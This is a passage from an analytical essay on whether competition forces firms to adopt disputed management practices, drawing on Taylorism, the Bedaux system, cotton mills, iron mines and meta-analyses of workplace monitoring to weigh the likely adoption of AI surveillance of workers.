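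An experiment in Indian textile plants gives firmer evidence that good practices can go unused. Bloom and his colleagues had consultants improve management in some plants and compared them with others. Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation, reports that productivity rose by 16.6 per cent in the first year in the plants that received the help. Quality defects fell by about half, machines broke down less, and incentive schemes improved attendance and efficiency. The researchers estimated that the changes raised yearly profit by about $325,000 per plant.

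*Does Management Matter?* (Bloom 2011) points to weak competition to explain why nobody had done this before. Chinese imports faced 50 per cent tariffs, and the government restricted foreign ownership. Good firms also struggled to expand. The researchers wrote on VoxEU, an economics website, that members of the owning family held every senior managerial post in every firm they studied. Owners were wary of giving outsiders control because overloaded courts made it hard to prosecute fraud, so well-managed firms could not grow large enough to drive out the others.

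These explanations do not involve worker resistance, so a forecaster counting cases should treat the absence of a practice as weak evidence that objectors stopped it, even where the practice would have been very profitable.

### Cotton mills where workers refused more machines

The cotton industry shows what happens when workers hold down output for decades. In 1910 mills around the world used similar machinery, much of it British, but differed widely in how many machines each worker tended. Clark (1987), in *Why Isn't the Whole World Developed?*, combined spinning and weaving machines into a single measure, the "loom-equivalent", and found that a New England worker tended 2.97, a British worker 2.04, an Indian worker 0.50 and a Chinese worker 0.48.

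He tested the usual explanations and rejected most of them. Low wages, which can lead employers to use more workers per machine to get more from the equipment, could account for at most 14.5 per cent of China's extra workers. Experience could explain only about 8 per cent of the gap between China and New England, even on generous assumptions. The workers also seemed capable of the job, since more than a quarter of the workforce in northern American mills had come from Poland, Portugal, Greece or Italy, where mills employed three to six times as many people per machine.

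Clark concluded that something in the local environment held down the number of machines each worker tended, and that in at least some places the immediate cause was workers refusing to take on more. A visitor to one Bombay mill in the 1920s reported that spinners would not tend more machines because so many others needed work. In 1928, employers' attempt to raise the number of machines per worker led to a major strike in the city's mills. Similar disputes broke out in Britain, and in France between 1900 and 1904. Much of this testimony comes from visiting British and American observers who thought the workers idle, and one of them based his judgement on watching two spinning frames for three minutes.

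The same visitor noted that spinners in another Indian mill would take on more machinery only at the "full rate of wages". If they meant pay in proportion to the extra machines, *w* would have equalled *g*, the employer would have saved nothing on labour, and the dispute would have been about who got the gain. Clark warns against treating union strength as the main explanation, because the number of machines in dispute was higher where wages were higher. Indian workers fought over two looms instead of one, French workers over four instead of three, and British workers over six instead of four. Clark could not say whether high wages produced the heavier workloads or the workloads produced the wages.

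Competition did not remove these differences in manning levels, mainly because low pay offset low output and tariffs protected most of the low-wage industries outside Asia from British cloth. Wages varied by about 16 to 1 between countries, but labour cost per unit of output varied by only about 3 to 1. Workers can therefore keep a practice out but earn less as a result. Clark calculated that Chinese mills could have paid about $4.35 a week instead of $0.54 if their workers had tended as many machines as the British.

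His figures also allow a rough check on the assumed speed of selection. After adjusting for the difference in machines per worker, he put the cost of turning cotton into cloth at 25 per cent below the British level in China and 9 per cent below it in India. If relative market share grew at twice the cost advantage, Chinese mills would have gained on Lancashire's by 50 per cent a year, and Indian mills by 18 per cent. From 1890 to 1910, the stock of spindles and looms grew by about 10 per cent a year in China, 5.1 per cent in India and 0.9 per cent in Lancashire. China and India thus gained on Lancashire by about 9 and 4 per cent a year, or roughly 0.4 times their cost advantage. At that rate, a firm with a 3.6 per cent advantage would need nearly half a century to double its relative share.

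This comparison is crude. Capital was harder to raise in Asia, the mills served partly different customers, and Japan's industry grew almost as fast as China's despite having no cost advantage on the same measure. Still, the comparison suggests that a multiplier of two overstates the effect of competition, at least in trade between distant countries.

### Iron-ore mines after Brazilian ore arrived

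*What Determines Productivity?* (Schmitz, 2005) examines a case in which competition overcame entrenched work rules. For almost a century, the mines of Minnesota, Michigan and Canada had the steel region around the Great Lakes to themselves because high transport costs kept foreign ore out. Their union contracts divided repair work among close to 30 job classes and barred machine operators from doing even simple repairs on their own machines, so a stopped machine had to wait for the right repair worker.

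In the early 1980s steel production collapsed on both sides of the Atlantic, and Brazilian iron ore producers looked for new customers. In 1978 Brazilian pellets, a processed form of ore, would have cost over 20 per cent more than local pellets in Chicago, but a few years later they would have cost over 20 per cent less. Minnesota's ore output fell by about half between 1980 and 1982, and every mine there closed at least temporarily while its owners considered whether to shut it for good.

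Unions then signed contracts that loosened the work rules, and many miners changed their practices voluntarily. By 1987 Minnesota's mines produced more than twice as much ore per hour of labour as in 1980. At the largest mine, repair staff fell from about half of the workforce to a quarter. Total employment also halved, although output returned to its earlier level.

Schmitz checked whether the productivity gain came from weak mines closing, as in the simplest version of selection. Closures never accounted for more than 7 per cent of it. In every year after 1980 when productivity was above its 1980 level, changes inside the surviving mines accounted for at least 73 per cent of the gain. He also found little effect from new technology, the scale of production or workers' education. The mines survived because the threat of closure changed what miners and managers were willing to accept.

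The threat lowered *c* in the adoption condition. Before 1980 a fight over work rules would have been expensive, and the industry could afford to avoid one. *Mining Surplus* (Greenwood and Weiss 2013), which models the episode formally, describes business and unions as sharing the surplus in that earlier period. Once the surplus vanished, workers who refused changes to work rules risked losing their jobs.

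The savings were also far larger than in the worked example. Labour took about a fifth of revenue in the Canadian industry, so the doubling of labour productivity would save about 10 per cent of revenue at unchanged pay. Materials took more than half of revenue, and their productivity rose by nearly 60 per cent because furnaces and trucks burned less fuel while other machines stood idle. That would save roughly another 20 per cent of revenue. Both figures are upper estimates of the savings from the new work rules, since other changes contributed a little.

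Earlier competition among the mines had not had this effect, even though different firms owned them. When Inland Steel opened a new Minnesota mine in the late 1970s, it faced essentially the same union contract and taxes as the other mines. No local mine could gain an edge over another by escaping the contract, so it worked like an industry-wide law. Brazilian producers were outside the union's reach and could undersell all the local mines.

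American railroads, by contrast, kept most of their restrictive work rules even after the deregulation of rail and trucking in the 1980s. Schmitz infers that competition must have increased only modestly. That may be right, but if forecasters treat surviving work rules as proof of weak competition, they can't test the claim that strong competition overcomes resistance. They have to measure competitive pressure separately, as Schmitz did with ore prices.

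Determined new owners, rather than a threat to the mine, overcame resistance to changing work practices at the Robe River iron-ore mine in Australia. They replaced the senior managers and abolished the old work practices on 31 July 1986. The union and the regional government resisted, and the mine shut down for some periods, but management won on most points within a few months. Production rose by about 75 per cent in five years and labour productivity tripled. Yet no other Australian mine challenged its own work practices for many years afterwards, even though a direct rival had tripled its productivity.

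### Du Pont and the Depression

Du Pont's trial of Taylor's methods helps separate the influence of cost savings from that of objections. The American chemical company set up an Efficiency Division in 1911 after its general manager read *The Principles of Scientific Management*. The two veteran managers who ran it timed jobs, set standard methods and machine speeds, and suggested better layouts and tools. According to Nelson, they could only advise, many executives ignored them, and they clashed with the company's employment department. They also could not show that their work saved much money. In 1914, after the use of specialist foremen in the dynamite-mixing department seemed to have caused several serious accidents, the company disbanded the division.

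This effort failed because the saving was uncertain, the new foremen seemed dangerous around explosives, and Du Pont, already well run, felt no urgent need for either. Worker resistance does not appear among the reasons. Some plants started their own time-study departments, but Du Pont did not create another central group until 1928, when it formed a small Industrial Engineering Division.

The Depression then made cost cutting urgent. The division grew from 28 engineers in 1930 to more than 200 in 1940. Its engineers rearranged work areas, cut the size of crews and set standard times with stopwatches and film. The outcome was therefore "delayed" by at least fourteen years for the company as a whole, and partly "narrowed", since Du Pont kept the engineers out of its offices and laboratories. Workers learned to earn more from the incentive plans than managers had intended, and the company eventually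 curtailed the plans but kept time study.

Nelson credits this revival to both cost pressure and Du Pont's success in avoiding labour unrest and powerful unions. Car and tyre makers went through the same Depression, but he writes that worker protests in the 1930s paralysed their industrial engineering departments, and companies curtailed or abandoned many of the departments' activities. Cost pressure made employers everywhere want the savings, but it did not determine whether they could get them without unacceptable labour unrest.

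Falling demand is also different from losing customers to a more efficient rival. Du Pont acted because money was short, and Nelson does not suggest that competitors had gained an advantage from time study. A recession can therefore revive a shelved practice in firms whose rivals never adopted it. This makes an economic downturn a better sign that a firm will adopt a practice than a rival's announcement.

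### When competition overrides resistance

Competition is most likely to override resistance when producers whom the objectors cannot influence can undersell a firm by more than its profit margin, and when workers believe the plant will close if they refuse. Workers then have their own reasons to agree, so the employer does not have to defeat them. Great Lakes miners faced both conditions.

Competitive pressure to adopt is much weaker when adoption saves only a few per cent of costs, when the main rivals all work under the same union contract or law, or when a firm has another advantage, such as better products or low wages. Objectors can then hold out for years, and the outcome depends more on what the employer wants and how much conflict it will tolerate. These conditions can end suddenly, and a new foreign supplier, a change of owner or a recession may bring back a practice that workers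 seemed to have defeated.

Applying this to AI requires an estimate of the saving, which varies widely among the practices called "AI". Schneider and Vipond (2023), in *The Past and Future of Work*, warn that a historical comparison on the wrong scale will produce a poor forecast. They think the First Industrial Revolution may be the only precedent for AI, because inventors then, like AI developers now, set out to replace human labour. If they are right, Taylorism, which was mostly meant to get more from the same workers, understates how strongly competition pushes firms to adopt AI that does the work itself.

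In the adoption condition, a firm's saving depends on how much the software raises output and on labour's share of cost. If software lets the same staff produce twice as much at the same pay, and labour is 30 per cent of cost, the firm saves 15 per cent of unit cost before any costs of conflict. Under the assumed multiplier of two, its relative market share doubles in under three years. If monitoring software instead raises output by 5 per cent, the firm saves only 1.4 per cent, and doubling takes about 25 years. In an office where wages make up 70 per cent of cost, the same monitoring would save 3.3 per cent, close to the saving in the worked example. A modest continuing cost from resignations, lawsuits or slower work could cancel either of these monitoring gains.

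Meta's keystroke recording does not fit well into either group, because the expected return came from a future AI product and not from faster work by the people it recorded. Rivalry over AI models gave Meta a reason to start the programme, but Meta still suspended it and considered a voluntary version. Such a pause does little harm if the advantage at stake is small. If the advantage is 3.6 per cent, a six-month delay would reduce an adopter's relative share by about 3.5 per cent. Meta may have valued the data far more highly than that, but the fact that it considered using volunteers suggests it did not think it needed every employee's keystrokes to keep up.

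Monitoring is harder to resist when it comes in a product that also automates the work. A firm that would give up a 1.4 per cent saving to avoid conflict with its workers may not give up 15 per cent, and the supplier may not offer a version without the monitoring. Workers who object only to being watched then have the most to gain from separating the monitoring from the automation, because the employer could drop the monitoring and keep most of the saving.

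## Whether close monitoring raises output

What an employer saves from a disputed practice depends on *g*, the fraction by which the practice raises output per worker. Taylor's followers reported gains of 100 per cent and more. If those gains came from close monitoring, competition gives firms a strong reason to adopt intrusive AI, but if they came from other changes made at the same time, a firm can drop the monitoring and keep most of the benefit.

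### Tabor and Link-Belt

Taylor's followers most often cited two Philadelphia companies, one of which was the Tabor Manufacturing Company. In 1904 Tabor had 105 people in its shop and 5 in its office. By 1910 it had 75 in the shop and 20 in the office, and witnesses told the Interstate Commerce Commission that the smaller workforce produced fully three times as much. On those figures, output per employee rose to about three and a half times its 1904 level. Drury records that the floor space hardly changed, the firm bought little new machinery, and workers reportedly took home 25 to 30 per cent more than they could have earned elsewhere.

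Link-Belt is a better test than Tabor, which had been losing money, because Link-Belt was already profitable and believed in 1903 that it ran a model shop. Its chairman, James Dodge, testified in 1910 that output per employee had doubled in six or seven years. Most good workers earned a bonus of 25 to 30 per cent. But total costs fell by no more than 20 per cent, partly because the company spent more on materials than on labour. It cut its prices by 10 to 15 per cent, which left shareholders with a gain of 5 to 10 per cent of the selling price.

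Drury thought that both sets of figures overstated what the system had done. The consultants had also introduced high-speed steel, an alloy that Taylor had helped to develop and that let machine tools cut metal much faster. Nobody could separate the effects of the steel and the new management, because a shop needed the instruction cards to get the full benefit of the steel. Dodge himself credited the doubling to the steel and the management together. Drury discounted the savings that the army reported at the Watertown Arsenal for the same reason.

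Costs would also have fallen somewhat in six years of ordinary progress. Both firms faced lower prices and more competitors in 1910 than in 1904, which suggested to Drury that other forces were reducing costs. If ordinary progress had raised output per worker by 3 per cent a year, it would explain part of Link-Belt's doubling and leave a gain of about two-thirds, before any allowance for the steel.

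The gains are also hard to attribute to the system because of which firms adopted it. Prosperous companies seldom reorganise, so consultants often arrived when a firm was doing badly, as Tabor was. Any competent new manager might have improved such a firm. Drury still attributed a good part of the gains at both companies to the system. He pointed out that Link-Belt's managers had extended it to their other plants, which they would hardly have done if they doubted its value.

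### Gains from keeping work moving

Much of the improvement came from changes that did not require timing workers. According to reports Drury collected, routing (planning the order and path of each job through a plant) often raised output by 30 or 40 per cent on its own and occasionally doubled it. The Canadian Pacific Railway credited this kind of planning with saving three days, or $300, on every locomotive it repaired. Drury wrote that nobody saw any danger in routing or standard equipment.

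Henry Gantt, one of Taylor's associates, raised productivity at a New Jersey cotton mill by perhaps 20 to 30 per cent, while wages rose by about 30 per cent in many departments. Labour cost per unit therefore hardly fell, but the owners still gained because the same buildings and machines produced more. Edith Wyatt, who investigated the health of the mill's workers, testified that in some departments practically all of the gain seemed to come from routing.

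Many workers left the mill after Gantt began to set tasks. He called them idlers, but Drury wondered whether the pace had been too fast for them. If the slower workers left, some of the rise in output per worker came from a change in who worked there, and a firm can get that gain only once from the same workforce.

Nelson reached a similar view from the records of the companies that hired Taylor's associates. He found that improvements in production and costs came overwhelmingly from removing delays and bottlenecks, better communication, and new or extended incentive wages. New techniques of work contributed little. He warned that no systematic accounting is possible, so this is a historian's judgement, not a measured breakdown. But it fits his findings that a third of the factories never began time study and that most executives were still satisfied with the consultants' work.

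Incentive wages require an employer to measure output, but counting finished pieces is much less intrusive than timing a worker's movements. Drury thought Taylor's system could probably not make people work much harder where employers had long paid by the piece. He thought time study was most useful for jobs that changed too often for managers to learn a reliable piece rate from experience. It quickly set a standard that would otherwise have taken years of bargaining and trial.

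### What the Hoxie inquiry found about time study

The case for timing workers also depended on whether the times were accurate. In the spring of 1914 the Commission on Industrial Relations heard almost unqualified opposition to Taylor's system from organised labour. It then had Robert Hoxie, an economist at the University of Chicago, compare both sides' claims with practice in the factories. He had two advisers: Robert Valentine, who represented employers' interest in management, and John Frey of the moulders' union, who represented labour.

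The investigators spent more than a year examining 35 shops and consulting firms. Taylor, Gantt, Emerson and other leaders of scientific management had named nearly all of the shops as good examples, so the investigators saw the system at its best.

The investigators found 17 sources of variation in the way observers timed jobs and set tasks, any one of which could greatly change the result. The observers were usually poorly paid and had little influence on how the shop was run. The investigators found no shop that was studying fatigue, although a standard time has to include an allowance for rest. They concluded that it was absurd to treat the resulting tasks as scientific facts that workers had no right to bargain over.

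The allowance added to the stopwatch time can alone decide whether a worker meets the standard. In Taylor's example of digging earth, the allowance was about 27 per cent of the measured time. Watertown added two-thirds, partly to give workers room to earn a premium. A job that takes 30 minutes by the stopwatch would get 38 minutes under the first rule and 50 under the second, so a worker who took 45 minutes would miss one standard and beat the other. This also weakens Taylor's evidence that Link-Belt's workers finished 98 per cent of their metal-cutting tasks on schedule, because generous times would produce that figure just as accurate ones would.

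The investigators praised improvements to machines, tools and storerooms, which workers welcomed. They found clear cases of employers driving timed workers too hard, especially women and girls, but did not conclude that employers generally did this. They thought a highly skilled observer could make time study fairer than the usual ways of setting pay.

They also judged that time study was economical only for routine, repetitive work, which seems to contradict Drury's view that it had the greatest advantage where jobs changed. The two views address different questions, because repetition spreads the cost of a study over more pieces but also gives ordinary piece rates time to achieve much the same result. Software that automatically records work reduces the cost of each study, so the limit to repetitive work matters less today.

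Nyland (1998), in *Taylorism and the Mutual-Gains Strategy*, disputes the idea that Valentine spoke for Taylor's side. He writes that Valentine had no practical experience of Taylor's system and joined the inquiry despite Taylor's express opposition. He adds that many readers judged the published report biased. Nyland was defending Taylor against the charge that Taylor was implacably hostile to unions.

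His objection is strongest against the inquiry's broad verdict that the system was autocratic, since readers' views on that depend partly on what they think of unions. It is weaker against the findings on time study, because the investigators identified specific sources of error in shops that the movement's own leaders had recommended.

### AI that helps and AI that watches

Recent research offers clearer evidence of gains from AI that assists workers than from AI that monitors them. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a field study in which access to an AI assistant raised customer-support agents' productivity by 15 per cent. The least experienced agents gained up to 30 per cent, while highly skilled agents gained almost nothing and in some cases did slightly worse work. If labour makes up 30 per cent of costs and pay does not change, a 15 per cent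 productivity gain cuts unit cost by about 3.9 per cent.

Surveillance has shown less benefit in experiments. *The Effects of Digital Surveillance and Managerial Clarity on Performance* reports a randomised trial in an online labour market. The researchers varied whether the employer used digital surveillance and whether it gave the workers' earlier productivity as the reason. They found no significant effect from the surveillance itself.

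Removing some monitoring can even help. Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Really Kneaded?*, worked with a large German bakery chain where many employees disliked being monitored through checklists. The researchers asked workers and managers how useful each checklist was and how long it took. The firm then dropped two of the most time-consuming and least valued checklists in a randomly chosen half of its shops. Sales rose, far fewer shop managers left, and measurable workplace problems did not increase. The experiment can't separate the effect of saved time from that of feeling trusted. The firm also dropped the checklists that looked worst, so it might not gain from dropping the rest.

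Software can also reduce an employer's costs without raising output, if workers accept less pay. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) reports that they do under AI management. It also cites studies of ride-hailing and delivery in which AI-managed workers worked longer hours for lower earnings.

This matters for the inevitability claim because lower costs give a firm a competitive advantage, whatever their source. In the adoption condition, if labour is 30 per cent of total cost, a firm that cuts pay by 5 per cent with no change in output lowers its unit cost by 1.5 per cent, slightly more than if it had raised output by 5 per cent. Competitive pressure could therefore spread a practice that does not raise productivity.

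However, workers who dislike the software may demand higher pay or leave. In *Let Me Check on You* (2026), the economist Milena Nikolova asked 2,172 Dutch adults to judge jobs that differed only in whether human supervisors, AI or both monitored safety. Respondents expected work to be less satisfying and less meaningful under AI monitoring, and adding human supervisors did not reduce the effect. They also thought that AI monitoring, with or without human supervisors, showed less respect for workers' privacy and dignity. The jobs were hypothetical, so the responses don't show how many people would resign.

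### Pooled evidence on electronic monitoring

Research on electronic monitoring goes back to the 1980s, so there are many studies to pool. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance*, combined 233 results from 70 independent samples. They expressed each result as a correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They included studies that introduced electronic monitoring, compared groups with and without it, or asked workers how much of it they experienced.

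| Outcome | Samples | People | Correlation with monitoring | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 32 | 9,497 | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Stress | 34 | 8,194 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Job satisfaction | 16 | 3,258 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Counterproductive behaviour | 11 | 2,815 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

Monitored workers reported slightly more counterproductive behaviour, such as working less than agreed, wasting the firm's resources and mistreating colleagues, even though monitoring is supposed to reduce it. Some of the difference may be because employers who suspect misconduct are more likely to install monitoring.

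The harms were small on average, but larger in studies of real workplaces than in laboratories. The correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.16 in the field and zero in the laboratory. For performance, it was 0.04 in the field and −0.03 in the laboratory, but both intervals included zero. One of the laboratory studies had undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes, which is weak evidence about the effects of working under a camera for years.

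A rough conversion puts these correlations into the terms of the adoption condition. Suppose half the workers are monitored, the standard deviation of output between workers is 20 per cent of the average, and labour is 30 per cent of total cost. A correlation of 0.04 then means about 1.6 per cent more output and a saving of about 0.5 per cent of unit cost. The top of the range for field studies, 0.11, means 4.4 per cent more output and a saving of about 1.3 per cent. The 5 per cent gain used earlier to compare monitoring with automation is therefore optimistic for a typical workplace.

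Results vary widely around the average. Siegel and colleagues estimated that the true correlation with performance varied between studies with a standard deviation of 0.10. On the same assumptions, the effect on output in most settings would range from a loss of about 8 per cent to a gain of about 7 per cent. Some of this spread reflects differences in research methods, but some firms could still profit from monitoring while others lose by it.

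Siegel and colleagues also tested conditions that resemble Taylor's system. Monitoring was more strongly correlated with lower job satisfaction where workers had to meet performance targets (−0.25) than where they had none (−0.08), and performance was no better with targets. Where the monitoring system gave workers feedback, monitoring was associated with considerably more stress (a correlation of 0.27) and, at best, slightly better performance (0.05).

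A second meta-analysis had similar results. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, Daniel Ravid, Jerod White and colleagues report that monitoring without an explicit purpose was not associated with better performance, and that workers had more positive attitudes when employers monitored openly and less invasively. The version they published in 2022 covered 94 samples and 23,461 people and found no evidence that monitoring improves performance. According to Scientific American, Ravid's team found that every type of monitoring was associated with more stress. The two meta-analyses draw on much of the same research, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent results would be.

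Half of the studies Siegel and colleagues pooled dated from 2009 or earlier, and field research had concentrated on call centres. Current AI can analyse speech, video and text that older systems could only store, and it may direct work far better than those systems did. The pooled results are therefore weak evidence about the most capable new products, but they put the burden of proof on anyone who assumes that closer monitoring must raise output.

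### Which gains require intrusion

Such averages combine the effects of several uses of information about workers. Historically, the most valuable use was coordination, and trucking is a modern example. In *Information, Decisions, and Productivity* (2003), the economist Thomas Hubbard studied the computers that American haulage firms installed in their trucks. Simple models recorded how drivers drove, while advanced ones also let dispatchers locate trucks and send them messages. Hubbard estimated that by 1997 the advanced computers had raised the use of capacity by 13 per cent in trucks that had them, and by 3 per cent across the industry. The gain came mainly from better decisions about which truck should carry which load.

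Dispatchers need the truck's location for coordination, but not a video of the driver's face or a score for each hour's work. Once a firm has the location data, it can easily use them to discipline drivers. But the uses that workers resent most are usually unnecessary for coordination, so a rule limiting what managers may do with the data would cost such a firm little.

Deterring theft requires closer observation, though often of a narrow kind. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2015) examined 392 American restaurants whose owners had installed software that searched sales records for signs of theft by staff. The restaurants adopted it at different times, which allowed comparisons between those that had the software and those that did not yet have it. Theft that the software could identify fell by about 22 per cent, or only some $24 a week per restaurant, while revenue rose by about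 7 per cent, or nearly $3,000 a week. Most of the employees stayed, so the change came from their behaviour. One explanation is that servers who could no longer steal put more effort into selling, which also increased their tips.

This is among the strongest evidence in favour of monitoring, even though the owners chose when to install the software. The software's success also fits an experiment that Daniel Nagin and colleagues ran in call centres in the 1990s. The employer varied how often it appeared to catch false claims of successful calls. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026) cites the experiment as evidence of "rational cheaters", workers who respond strategically to how closely an employer checks on them. But many of the employees did not cheat more when checks became rarer. An employer that watches everybody causes stress and resentment across the whole workforce, but gains only from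 the workers whom the checks restrain.

Restaurant software also examined transactions that the business had to record anyway. This is intrusive because it traces a loss to a named person, but it does not require cameras in a home or a record of every keystroke. Narrow targets can also raise effort. Siegel and colleagues mention an experiment in which airline captains saved more fuel when they had a specific limit to meet. Fuel is easy to measure and matters directly to the airline, whereas keystrokes are a poor measure of most office work.

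The evidence that close monitoring raises output is weakest for effort in general, and watching workers can reduce output. Ethan Bernstein's *The Transparency Paradox* (2012) describes an experiment at a Chinese mobile-phone factory where workers had found quicker ways to assemble phones but hid them when managers were watching, because the methods broke the rules. When Bernstein had curtains put around a few production lines, output on those lines rose by 10 to 15 per cent. Managers still knew how much each line produced but could no longer watch how workers did it. The experiment was small and took place in one factory, and part of the gain may have come from fewer distractions.

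Taylor's system depended on finding such methods, yet the supervision he recommended gave workers reasons to hide them. Monitoring can also weaken motivation. *When an AI Judges Your Work* cites an experiment by David Dickinson and Marie Claire Villeval (2008) in which effort fell once monitoring passed a certain threshold. Moderate checking can therefore help even where intensive checking does harm.

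The effect of publishing individual results also depends on the workplace. Microeconomic Insights' *Performance management and workplace culture* describes an American transport firm partway through a programme to shift its values towards teamwork. Researchers randomised which sites posted employees' performance for colleagues to see. Drivers improved at sites the programme had not yet reached, but did worse where it had already taught people to cooperate. A firm that copies a rival's successful ranking scheme can end up with lower output.

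Firms may also misread their own data. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) is based on a two-year study of Amazon's warehouses and interviews with 16 workers. It reports discrepancies between the work the tracking system recorded and the work people did, which someone had to correct by hand. An employer who judges the system by its own scores can mistake better scores for more output, much as Link-Belt's 98 per cent could have reflected easy standards.

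Monitoring also captures workers' knowledge, and AI has made this gain more important. An employer that wants to train software on how its staff work, as Meta did with keystrokes, has to record them in some detail, so it cannot get this benefit without the intrusion. The benefit also depends on whether workers cooperate. *Labor as Capital* reports an online survey experiment in which workers who learned that surveillance data might train AI models said they would be less willing to document their work and more likely to evade monitoring. Employers can expect better data from people who have agreed to provide it, perhaps in return for pay or a promise about their jobs.

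## How workers and supervisors resisted inside the plant

Few people who worked under Taylor's methods had a union contract or a law to protect them. They could still change an employer's plans, because a system that saves a few per cent of costs leaves little money to spend on conflict. In the adoption condition, strikes and quarrels among managers raise the cost of conflict (*c*), and holding back production lowers the gain in output (*g*). Workers can also win a generous standard time, which raises the extra pay (*w*) without raising output.

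Workers can obtain generous standard times by slowing down while an observer times them. If this makes the standard time 20 per cent too long, someone who then works at the normal pace scores 72 Bs an hour under the Bedaux formula, instead of the 60 an accurate time would give. The worker's pay rises by 15 per cent, supervisors and support staff share another 5 per cent, and the employer pays 20 per cent more in wages for the same output. With labour at 30 per cent of cost, unit cost rises by 6 per cent. The supervisors' share also gave them a reason to keep quiet about overlong standard times.

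### Factories that never timed anyone

According to Nelson, controversy kept time study from ever starting in one-third (roughly 55 to 60) of the factories that Taylor's associates reorganised. The outcome there was "narrowed", as the owners kept the new schedules, tools and cost records but did without time study, the part that workers disliked most.

Much of the controversy probably came from supervisors and executives, although Nelson does not break it down by group. The consultants' other changes, such as new schedules and records, affected foremen and managers more than machine operators. Taylor's own work at Bethlehem Steel had brought him into escalating conflict with the company's managers.

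The one-third figure could understate or overstate how much resistance limited time study. These firms had chosen to pay for a consultant, and many already favoured reform, so resistance may have stopped time study more often where managers were less enthusiastic. But some of the plants may have introduced time study later through another consultant, in which case resistance only delayed it. That could easily have happened, since the consultants who flourished after 1915 specialised in time study.

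Open strikes were much rarer. Nelson names strikes at five plants from this period: the Watertown Arsenal, the clothing maker Joseph & Feiss, and three American Locomotive Company plants. His list may be incomplete, but counting only strikes would miss most of the resistance.

### Foremen who lost their authority

Foremen in late nineteenth-century factories organised materials and labour, directed the machines, recorded costs, and hired and fired workers. Central planning took away most of these powers. At Joseph & Feiss in Cleveland, foremen could no longer hire or fire. Managers handed out batches of work in numerical order so that supervisors could not favour anyone, and staff from a new employment department visited workers at home and asked for complaints about their foremen.

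Foremen seldom went on strike, but consultants needed their help, and the foremen knew where the studies had gone wrong. Steven Kreis, in Nelson's 1992 volume, reports that many British foremen and works managers saw the Bedaux system as an attack on their authority. They responded with sabotage, including by exposing errors in the engineers' studies. Employers who had told workers that the standards were scientific could hardly defend them once their own foremen had shown the standards were wrong.

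In the United States, foremen kept some influence over what the experts could do. At a Westinghouse plant in Mansfield, Ohio, the time-study engineer could propose new methods only "in cooperation with the foremen". Nelson concluded that industrial engineering did not seriously threaten the status quo, except when consultants like Bedaux carried it out.

Some of today's systems may meet less of this opposition because they involve fewer supervisors. Minotakis and Faras cite the theorist Matteo Pasquinelli, who argues that on platforms the algorithm replaced the manager before it replaced the worker. Where software assigns the deliveries and sets the pay, a company has no foreman who can quietly tell head office that the numbers are wrong.

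### Strikes over rate cuts

Nelson found that workers were often right to fear that time study would lead to pay cuts. He attributed the strikes at American Locomotive, where Harrington Emerson had worked, and at Joseph & Feiss to managers who could not resist using the stopwatch for quick savings.

Firms that copied the method without a consultant could fare worse. In early 1913 managers at the tyre maker Firestone told Robert Holmes, an employee with no experience of time study, to find out why tyre workers earned so much. He timed the workers for a day and decided that the piece rates were too high. Firestone cut the rates, and the workers began the industry's most serious labour conflict before the 1930s.

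David Goldberg's chapter in Nelson's 1992 volume describes the strike at Joseph & Feiss, where skilled pressers walked out in January 1909 over wage cuts that they put at 25 to 50 per cent, fines for damaged work and a book of 23 rules. Anyone even a few minutes late had to report to the supervisor's office, and nobody could leave the plant at lunchtime. More than 600 women joined the men on the picket lines. The company won after a month because enough workers had stayed loyal and it had hired enough strikebreakers to replace others. It kept all 23 rules, so the immediate outcome was "unchanged".

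Goldberg nevertheless counts the strike among the reasons the company soon added a large welfare programme. Workers eventually got medical care, better chances of promotion and, in 1919, a five-day week. The company also supervised them more closely, visiting every absentee at home, inspecting lockers and telling women how to dress. By spending more on its workers, it was able to keep an intrusive system, and yearly staff turnover fell from 150 per cent in 1910 to 41 per cent in 1923.

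### Holding back output

Workers can restrict output without a strike, a petition or any public statement. Mathewson (1931) studied the practice among non-union workers in *Restriction of output among unorganized workers*. The study had no obvious bias towards labour, since a personnel research foundation sponsored it and Henry Dennison, a manufacturer and active member of the Taylor Society, wrote one of the additional chapters.

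In his 1928 survey, Mathewson found widespread efforts to hold down production to protect wages or jobs. According to Nelson, attitudes at General Motors, Westinghouse and other giants known for advanced management were no different from those in smaller, less modern plants. General Motors and Westinghouse both used Emerson's time studies and incentive wages, methods that Taylor had promised would end output restriction by making it pointless.

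The survey does not show how much output employers lost, but the earlier worked example suggests that even a modest loss can remove most of the saving.

Restriction of output is also easy to overlook when classifying outcomes. A plant where workers quietly agree on a daily limit looks "unchanged" because the employer still has the stopwatch, the standards and the bonus. Disappointing savings may eventually lead the firm to drop part of the system, though not necessarily the part workers want gone. Du Pont gave up much of its incentive pay but kept the stopwatch.

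### The strikes against the Bedaux system

The Bedaux system provoked much more open conflict, and a sample weekly record from British-American Tobacco in 1929 suggests why. Average output in a group of packing and handling jobs had risen about 70 per cent, from 23 Bs an hour before the system to 40. The bonus began only above 60 Bs an hour, and no job averaged that much over the week, so few workers can have earned any. Some of the gain may have come from better organisation, but from the workers' side, output had risen sharply for the same pay.

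Between 1929 and 1939 British officials received reports of 36 stoppages against the system, most often in chemicals, engineering and textiles. Kreis had reliable information on 28 of them and gives an average length of 20 days. He also reports that twelve lasted 30 to 60 days and two lasted more than four months, at Boulton & Paul in 1931 and Richard Johnson & Nephew in 1934. That many long strikes would push the average above 20 days, so his figure is probably too low.

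About 200 British firms took up the system in the same period, so fewer than one in five faced a recorded strike. Those that did could often afford it. If overheads and profit make up 30 per cent of a firm's sales, and the firm works 300 days a year and never makes up lost production, a strike of 20 working days costs about 2 per cent of a year's sales. A system that saves 3.6 per cent of sales a year recovers this in seven months. A four-month strike costs about 10 per cent, which takes nearly three years to recover.

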